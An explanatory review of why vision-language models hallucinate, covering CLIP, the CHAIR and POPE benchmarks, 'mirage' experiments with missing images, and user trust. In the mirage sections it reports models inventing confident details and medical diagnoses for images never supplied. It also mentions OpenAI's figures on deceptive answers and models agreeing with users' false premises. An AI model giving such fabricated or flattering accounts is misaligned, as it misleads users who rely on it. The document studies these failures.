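# Hallucination in vision-language models: why it persists despite zero-shot generalisation, and what it does to user trust

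## How vision-language models work, and what zero-shot generalisation and hallucination mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. A VLM can often do such a task without training on labelled examples of it, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. VLMs also hallucinate, meaning they make claims about an image's content that the image does not support.

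In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, an early study of the problem, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) gave a captioning model a photograph of a table laid with a plate of food but no fork. The model captioned it "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." To see where the fork might have come from, they compared the caption with the output of two simpler models. One predicted objects from the image alone and produced bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its first guess was "fork". The error fitted the usual wording of captions better than the picture. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, and the captioner was far narrower than a modern VLM, but current models still make the same kind of mistake.

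### From image to answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch and its surroundings. The projector is a small network that converts those vectors into the format the decoder uses for words. The decoder, a large language model, receives the converted vectors, or visual tokens, along with the user's question, and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

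The projector can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an influential open model whose projector is a single matrix W. Multiplying the encoder's output Z by this matrix gives the sequence of visual tokens, H = W · Z. Alibaba's more recent Qwen3-VL also has an encoder, a projector and a decoder. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector is a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, and extra connections carry features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the decoder.

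The decoder assigns a probability to an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each token xᵢ thus depends on the image, the question and everything the decoder has written so far. Once the decoder has written "a plate of food with broccoli and a", those words make "fork" a likely continuation whatever the photograph shows. The language prior is the answer that the text and the model's training make most likely before the image is taken into account. Grounding is how much the answer depends on the image supplied.

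Developers train these parts in stages. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining the vision encoder, aligning the projector with an already pretrained language model, instruction-tuning the whole system, and finally applying reinforcement learning. LLaVA's alignment stage used 595,000 image-caption pairs and changed only the matrix W. Its second stage used 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with model answers, and changed both W and the decoder while the encoder stayed frozen. Qwen3-VL's developers used much more data, with about 67 billion tokens to align the projector and then roughly 2.1 trillion to train every part, before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

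A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the example answers in LLaVA's instruction data. It was given human captions and lists of object coordinates but not the images, and it wrote as if it could see them. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suspected that synthetic answers like these contain details the image does not support, and that models learn to add such details too. They suggested this might explain why InstructBLIP, a model tuned on shorter answers from public datasets, hallucinated less than competing models, but they did not test this explanation in isolation.

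Some VLMs depart from the standard design. Llama-3.2-Vision uses cross-attention, in which dedicated decoder layers look up image information held outside the text sequence. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 8 such layers out of 40. Other models have no separate encoder and feed image patches to the decoder through a light conversion step. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most modern models still build on a pretrained encoder, though encoder-free models such as Google's Gemma 4 12B are now in production.

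A VLM is trained to predict text, and it can get better at this without using the image. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) tracked a small encoder-free decoder of 323 million parameters as it trained on document images. Its prediction error fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a logarithmic unit) between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. Replacing the document with a plain grey image never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the progress was in language. Large public models used the image more. On the same documents, the arrangement of the image lowered the error by 0.53 to 0.76 nats for three encoder-free families, including Gemma 4 12B, and by 0.65 to 0.82 nats for recent models with an encoder. A falling training error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use the image, although it may well have.

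### Zero-shot generalisation

The modern meaning of "zero-shot" in vision owes much to CLIP, a model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Until then, standard image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from labelled examples, whereas CLIP learned to match images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in a shared space. Each training step used a batch of N images and their N texts, moving the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N false pairs further apart.

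To classify a photograph, the user writes the name of each candidate class into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." CLIP computes the similarity sₖ between the photograph and each sentence k, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(k | image) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ is a number that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way. The previous attempt at the same feat had reached 11.5%. CLIP's score equalled that of the original ResNet-50, a well-known classifier that had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, of which CLIP used none.

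Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to mean generalisation to unseen datasets, which they treated as a stand-in for unseen tasks. The content of those datasets can still be familiar to the model. CLIP's training data must have included many images of forks alongside the word "fork", but CLIP had no labelled training set for the particular test. Zero-shot CLIP beat a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50 features on 16 of 27 datasets, but did poorly at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

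The formula makes the probabilities sum to one across whatever names the user supplies. If the options are "fork", "knife" and "spoon", the model still picks one of them as the best match for a photograph of a bare table, unless the user adds an option for none.

Today's VLMs take the idea further by removing the list of classes. The user describes the task in ordinary language ("list the items on this receipt that cost more than ten pounds") and the decoder writes a free-form answer. Many of these models combine an encoder from the CLIP family, whose training method has its own weaknesses, with the general knowledge and instruction-following of a language model.

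Researchers have proposed four explanations for why such general models assert things that are not there, and all four could be partly true. Good benchmark scores may overstate how much the models use images. The vision encoder may lose visual evidence before the decoder can use it. The language prior may override evidence that does reach the decoder. Training and scoring may reward answering over abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient.

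### Kinds of hallucination

The invented fork is an object hallucination, in which the model's output includes an object that is not in the image. The output can also give a real object the wrong attribute, such as describing a white plate as blue. A relation error misstates how real objects are connected, as when a caption puts the bowl on top of the plate when the bowl is beside it. Leaving something out does not count as hallucination, because a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list every object on the table.

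These errors may have different sources inside a model. Liu and colleagues found that damping the components they had linked to object hallucination also reduced relation errors, but not attribute errors.

A mirage is a failure in which the model confidently describes, or answers a question about, an image it was never given. For example, a person might ask "What is on this table?" but forget to attach the photograph, and the model describes a table anyway. Experiments have produced many mirages.

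### Two ways of counting: CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It compares the objects in a caption with the objects that human annotators recorded for the image, and yields two numbers:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

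Suppose a model writes four captions: "a bowl of broccoli and a fork on a dining table", "a dog on a couch", "a man on a skateboard" and "a cat beside a laptop". Only the fork is absent from its image. One of the ten objects mentioned is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 10%, and one of the four captions contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIRₛ is 25%. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning models hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on the main test set.

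The original measure covers only the 80 object categories in the MSCOCO image collection, so it would miss an invented napkin. It is also sensitive to caption length. If each mention had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a caption with two mentions would contain an error 19% of the time, and one with eight mentions 57% of the time. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt from "a short caption" to "a brief description", LLaVA's captions grew about 40% longer and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so length does not fully explain the increase.

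Researchers now usually ask models for a detailed description and, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes, count how many whole captions, rather than sentences, contain a hallucination. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a hallucinated object in 35% of captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 53% from LLaVA-1.5-7B. These rates are higher than those from 2018, but the captions are not comparable.

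Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the dependence on caption length. It uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" In their main test, each image came with six questions, three about objects that were present and three about absent ones. POPE has three versions, which differ in how they pick the absent objects. The random version picks them at random, so the photograph of the table might get a question about a zebra. The popular version uses absent objects that are common across the whole image collection, such as a person or a car. The adversarial version uses absent objects, such as the fork, that often appear alongside the ones present.

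The adversarial version targets models' tendency to hallucinate objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Li and colleagues found that, in photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten most often seen with dining tables. InstructBLIP, the best model they tested, had an F1 score of 89.3 on random questions, 83.5 on popular ones and 78.5 on adversarial ones.

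F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of present objects to which it answers "yes". It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, six adversarial questions about the table might cover a bowl, broccoli and a carrot, which are there, and a fork, a knife and a cup, which are not. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to the fork and gets everything else right, three of its four "yes" answers are correct. The results table below compares this model with one that always answers "yes" and with the expected performance of a coin flip.

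| Answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error (the fork) | 83.3% | 75% | 100% | 85.7 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |

A model that always answers "yes" scores a higher F1 on POPE than a coin flip, although its answers carry no information about the image. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question and scored 66.67. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of adversarial questions and scored 66.98. An F1 in the high sixties on POPE is therefore close to worthless, and readers also need to know the proportion of "yes" answers. The score for constant "yes" answers also depends on POPE's even split between present and absent objects. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses a related test with three absent objects for every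 present one, on which constant "yes" answers would be only 25% accurate.

In the two models Li and colleagues checked, objects that a model answered "no" about when asked directly rarely appeared in its captions. None of the 1,303 objects to which InstructBLIP answered "no" did, and for MiniGPT-4 the figure was 5 of 1,445. This supports using POPE for objects, but POPE does not test attributes, relations or mirages. Recent models no longer show the always-yes pattern, but they still hallucinate. The five that Liu and colleagues examined, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, hallucinated on 12.6% to 15.9% of adversarial items.

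### Looking inside a model

To find out why a model wrote "fork", researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, because they can't learn the reason from scores.

A logit is the raw score the decoder gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes" shows which answer the model favours on a POPE question, and by how much. An attention head is a component that weights other tokens and draws information from them into a given token. Some heads in a VLM carry information from visual tokens to the words of the answer.

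A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. Saini and colleagues, for instance, trained probes on the visual tokens at each decoder layer to detect the 80 MSCOCO object categories. If a probe can detect from the activations that an image contains no fork, the model has that information but does not necessarily use it.

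Activation patching tests whether a model uses visual information by intervening on its internal activations. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with noise added to the visual tokens, then repeats the noisy run with one component restored to its normal value. Suppose the logit difference in favour of the correct answer, "no", is +3 in the normal run and −1 in the noisy run, and restoring one attention layer brings it to +1. Restoring that layer recovers 2 of the 4 points lost, which suggests that the layer passes on visual information that matters for the answer.

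Researchers can use such tools to try to distinguish representation failures, where the model never encoded the visual evidence it needed, from utilisation failures, where it encoded the evidence but still answered wrongly.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

The effect of a hallucination on a user depends partly on how the user treats the model's answers. The standard terms for this come from earlier research on autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a VLM means acting on the output, for example by setting out no more cutlery because the model has listed a fork.

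People's trust in a system may not match their use of it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it and use it because the alternative is more work. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, identifies Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude as one of the two that the field cites most. The other treats trust as an intention to accept risk. Separating attitude from behaviour is useful in practice because a questionnaire can measure attitude, while measuring behaviour requires a record of choices.

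Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. In an example from Lee and See, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much a user's trust varies with a system's capability. A user who trusts a model that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution.

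Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured misuse and disuse of AI advice by having people make a judgement, see an AI's suggestion and then decide. They counted misuse when a person who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer, and disuse when a person who had been wrong rejected its correct one.

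## The view that high benchmark scores overstate how much models look

Hallucination is puzzling partly because the same models do so well on tests of image understanding. One response is to doubt the tests. If a model can answer many questions correctly from their wording, its scores overstate how much it uses the image, and it is less surprising that it describes objects that aren't there.

### How often recent models get images wrong

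Recent models still make many errors about images, although the published rates measure different things. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 2,170 questions about images. The GPT-5 and Gemini models had overall hallucination rates of 26% to 35%. Those rates combine false claims about objects, false claims about world knowledge, and failures to handle the instruction, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken premise. The paper's separate rates for objects come closer to hallucination as this report defines it.

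| Model | Overall | Object existence | Attributes | Relations | Failure to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 23.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 98.0% |

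Questions that a model should have declined to answer raise the total error rates. On questions about whether an object was present alone, the GPT-5 and Gemini models were wrong 14% to 23% of the time, and a small open model from an earlier generation did better than all of them.

The absolute hallucination rates are probably too high. The scoring method flags answers that resemble a known wrong answer, and Zhou and colleagues note that long answers trigger it more easily. When they compared it with human judgements, the accuracy, recall and F1 they reported imply that people agreed with only about 55% of its flags, though it caught about 90% of the hallucinations people found. They then used fuzzing, a technique borrowed from software testing, to alter the questions and images automatically, for example by adding irrelevant text or a distracting background. This raised GPT-5.2's overall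 rate from 28.2% to 34.2%.

A harder test gives the model several images at once. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, found an average accuracy of 36.1% across 29 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 64.4%, and GPT-5 scored 63.1%. The wrong answers include miscounting objects, picking the wrong image and denying an object that is there, so the average error rate of about 64% is not a hallucination rate. On questions about whether an object was present, the average was 49.4% and GPT-5 scored 78.4%. When Min and colleagues asked about each image separately and combined the answers, accuracy rose for every model they compared, so some of the errors come from handling many images together and not from failing to recognise the object.

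Newer models do better, but not on everything. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students collected questions that people find easy but leading models failed in late 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 67% of the image questions correctly and GPT-5.5 about 59%, while both scored around 84% on the text questions. The benchmark has only about 43 image questions, chosen because earlier models got them wrong, and the errors include miscounting as well as hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged. Its image evaluations test whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests. Neither the factual-error result nor the image evaluations measure how often the model hallucinates about images.

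### Answers about images that were never there

The best evidence for doubting the benchmarks comes from Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 open-ended questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories, and called the set Phantom-0. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 through the developers' APIs, with no image and no mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

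The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, often with very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the image showed, one model described Saturn, another Mars and another the Moon.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In ordinary chat products the models detected the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the rates back up. Training matters too. OpenAI reported that deceptive answers to chart questions with the charts removed fell from 87% for its o3 model to 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which it had trained to report missing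 inputs. A high mirage rate therefore seems to reflect what the prompt implies and what developers have rewarded, and is not a fixed property of VLMs.

Asadi and colleagues tested medical mirages by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a non-existent image 200 times for each of five types, such as a skin mole or a brain scan. "Normal" was among the common answers, but the model reported disease much more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. They tested only one model in this experiment, telling it that there was an attachment and asking for a final diagnosis. One guess is that the model fills the gap with a typical case, and written medical cases mostly involve patients with something wrong. Whatever the reason, a user whose photograph fails to upload could still receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

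### How much accuracy survives without the image

Mirages would matter less for benchmarks if the made-up answers were usually wrong. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six well-known benchmarks of image and video understanding, first normally and then with the images removed. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

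On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the high end.

This ratio gives credit for luck. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 60/80 = 75%. But a model that picked at random would score 25%, and those 25 points sit in both numbers. Writing c for the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer measure is:

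corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

In the example, this is (60 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 35/55, or about 64%. The correction assumes that the model either gets a question right without guessing or guesses at random. On that assumption, it gets 73% of the questions right without guessing when it has the image and 47% when it doesn't, and 47/73 is again about 64%.

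Correcting for chance matters most when questions have few answer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 80% with the scans and 50% by guessing at random without them, its mirage score would be 62.5%, even though it had gained nothing from the question text.

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to work out both scores for three models on three of the benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medical questions, both with five options per question. MMMU-Pro covers university subjects and has four options per question.

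| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
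| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

After correction, these models can achieve between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance performance from the text alone. That is a lot for tests of visual understanding, but much less than the headline figure. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may get more from the images than the other two models do, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

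Its figures also conflict with Asadi and colleagues' claim in the paper that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them. The two sets of results may come from different runs, but the claim looks too strong.

### Where the answers come from

A model can answer an image question without the image if the wrong options are implausible, if the question describes the case so fully that the image is redundant, or if the question was in its training data. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about those particular datasets.

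To test how well a model could score from such clues alone, they trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading VLMs they compared it with and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of models with access to the X-rays.

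This result is damning for the benchmark, but it shows little about the VLMs. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test, whereas neither the radiologists nor the leading VLMs had that preparation. Its success shows that the questions contain clues to their answers, which can be learned from enough examples. It does not show whether a VLM given the X-ray uses those clues or the image.

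Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 without the images, either omitting them without comment or stating in the prompt that the image was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. Benchmark designers who screen out questions answerable from the text alone by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of them.

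The authors suggest that the model works in two modes, and that pretending to see lets it draw on patterns it does not use when guessing. That is possible, but the extra instruction might have changed other things, such as how long the model reasoned or how cautious it was. They tested only one model this way and describe their explanation as inferential.

The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks, many of them because of lucky guesses. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions.

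On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions remained that none of the three models had answered correctly without images. With the images, the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so they must have been using the images. On the 240 questions that remained in MicroVQA, however, they scored only 15% to 23%, which is about what guessing would give. This low score need not mean that the models ignored the microscopy images, because the filter keeps questions that are very hard or whose wording points to a wrong answer. But it gives no sign that the models could use the images on those questions.

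### Damaging and changing the image

Removing the image is a crude test, because images are rarely missing in normal use. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead weakened or altered the image and checked whether the answers changed. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on POPE's yes/no questions about objects.

Lan and colleagues first deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the decoder. With 75% of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Each token also carries information about its surroundings, so the remaining quarter may still describe most of the picture. They therefore also blacked out 75% of the image area, which reduced accuracy on POPE from 94–98% to 76–81%.

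Without images, scores fell to between 50% and 57%, little or no better than chance. This is important evidence against any claim that VLMs do well on hallucination tests without using the images. It also shows why the mirage score needs to be corrected for chance. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% with images and 50% without, which gives a mirage score of 52% but a corrected score of zero.

In more revealing experiments, Lan and colleagues changed only the object in question. They took photographs containing an object, such as a baseball glove, and blacked out its exact shape. When asked whether the object was present, the models answered "yes" 93% to 99% of the time before the change and 67% to 94% of the time after it. Some of the later answers were reasonable, because a glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand is fair evidence of a glove. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object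 also hid its outline, and "yes" answers fell to between 44% and 84%.

Replacing the object with something unrelated is a fairer test, because the correct answer becomes "no". The six models given this test still answered "yes" between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. An image editor powered by Gemini 3 made the replacements, and any picture where it left a second glove would make the models look worse than they are. But editing mistakes alone are unlikely to explain rates this high.

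Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". The preference was strong for the original photographs and almost disappeared when there was no image. For the altered photographs it was in between, so the rest of the scene was making the models more likely to answer "yes". They were using the image, but they inferred the glove from the player and the field instead of checking for it. That inference raises benchmark scores when the usual object is in its usual place, but it produces a wrong answer when the object is missing, as with the plate of food that had no fork.

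The models also rarely answered "unknown" when that option was allowed. Six of the seven never chose it when given no image, although Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the picture.

### Signs of the behaviour inside a model

These experiments compare a model's answers under different inputs, so they cannot show whether a particular answer depended on the image when the image was intact. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of whether it did in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

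They needed examples of answers that did and did not use the image, but no one can tell them apart by reading them. As a substitute, they ran each question with and without its image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if its response without the image was that it could not answer. They then trained probes to predict the label from the activations when the image was present. To stop the probes from relying on the question's topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where a small change of wording, with the same image, changed the label.

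On these matched pairs, simple probes of the models' main stream of activations were 57% to 75% accurate, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the responses was 45% to 67% accurate. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probes reached 68% and the text classifier 67%.

Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97%. That number is easy to misread because the probe had access to the run that determined the right answer. The label depends on what the model wrote when the image was missing.

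The bigger problem is that the labels count an answer as mirage-like whenever the model gives it both with and without the image. A model may do this because it ignored the image, or because the image confirmed what the text suggested. If a question asks about the colour of a fire engine, a model that ignores the photograph will answer "red", and so will a model that examines it carefully. The probes therefore detect something about questions on which the text and the image lead to the same response, which is not necessarily a failure to look.

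Ben-Levi and colleagues go on to suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms something like an internal picture of an image that is not there and answers from that. Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions are short and offer few clues. To measure the clues, they compared the probability the model gives the correct answer a* after reading the question Q with the probability it gives after an empty prompt Q₀ such as "What is the answer?":

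index = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀)

For Ovis, the question text made the right answer more likely on MMMU-Pro (an average of 1.20) and MedXpertQA (0.30), but less likely on VQA-RAD (−0.41). If text clues cannot explain the answers on VQA-RAD, perhaps something like an imagined scan does.

This idea is interesting but has little support. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and on those that did not. This did not improve the probes, though one might expect it to if the two groups involved different mechanisms. The researchers present the split as a hypothesis and note that testing it would require intervening on the activations.

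### How much of the puzzle this removes

If benchmark scores overstate how much models look, that partly explains why high-scoring models still hallucinate, though it explains more for some benchmarks than for others. High scores on multiple-choice benchmarks that mix images with expert knowledge are weak evidence of good vision, and a model that does well on them could easily misread a photograph. A claim that a VLM outperforms radiologists deserves little weight until someone has run the same test without the scans.

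But a model that could have answered from the text may still have looked at the image. The fire engine question can distinguish the two only if the engine in the photograph is yellow. Of the experiments here, the object replacements come closest to that test. The six models wrongly said "yes" to between about a quarter and two thirds of the questions, so they looked at the object some of the time and relied on its surroundings at others.

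Noticing that an image is missing is also a different task from noticing that an object is missing. To avoid a mirage, a model has to notice that there is no image at all, whereas to avoid inventing a fork, it has to examine a full picture of a table and notice that one likely item is absent. Getting better at the first would not obviously help with the second. None of these studies tested whether models that produce more mirages also invent more objects when they do have an image.

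This explanation is weakest for POPE. Most of the open models scored at chance without an image, so their accuracy of 94% to 98% depended on the photographs, yet they still got some answers wrong. The explanation is similarly weak for captions, which have no answer options to eliminate and no question whose wording might give the answer away. Inflated scores cannot explain why a model that makes good use of a photograph still mentions a fork that isn't there.

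## The view that the image encoder loses the evidence

A model might rely on a photograph of a table and still invent a fork because its encoder passed on too little detail. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that any VLM built on a pretrained vision encoder inherits that encoder's limitations. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "visual-origin hallucination" for errors caused by faulty visual features or a poor match between image and text vectors. They think researchers have put too much weight on language priors, especially for short answers, where the model has written little text that could mislead it.

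The argument starts from a point of logic. If the encoder E turns two images into the same visual tokens, the decoder must give the same probabilities for both:

E(image₁) = E(image₂) ⟹ p(answer | image₁, question) = p(answer | image₂, question)

Suppose an encoder produces identical tokens for two photographs, one with a fork and one without. A decoder that picks its most likely answer will give the same answer for both when asked whether there is a fork, so it will be wrong about one of them, however capable it is. In practice, encoders rarely produce identical tokens for different photographs, but the difference may be too small for the decoder to use.

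### What matching images to captions rewards

Many VLM encoders learned by CLIP's method of matching images to captions. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of image i and caption j, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a batch of N images and their captions, Radford and colleagues minimised this contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

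The first logarithm scores how well CLIP picks each image's caption, and the second how well it picks each caption's image.

CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. Suppose the photograph of the table has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the others, and τ is 0.01. CLIP then gives the right caption a probability of 99.99%, and the loss is about 0.00007. With a loss this small, training changes the encoder almost not at all, even if the image vector doesn't record how many pieces of broccoli there are. If the batch also held a caption that differed only in the number of pieces, and the image were equally similar to both, the probability would fall to 50% and the loss would rise to 0.69. Without near-identical captions like this one, training does little to make the encoder record the count. It does even less to make the encoder record absent objects, because people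 seldom write captions that mention a missing fork.

Radford and colleagues chose this method for its efficiency. They had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted an unordered set of words. Training the model to match images with captions, instead of predicting words, made learning another four times faster.

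Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that such models rely little on word order. They gave models an image and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, another image-text model, gave the second, incorrect caption a probability of 81%. When the captions swapped the attributes of two objects, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models still paired images with captions nearly as well after the researchers shuffled the words.

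CLIP picked the correctly ordered caption out of five 46% of the time, and fine-tuning it with altered captions as extra wrong answers raised this to 86%. The gain is probably inflated, because the altered captions resembled some of the wrong answers in the test, but it still suggests that better training examples can fix much of the problem.

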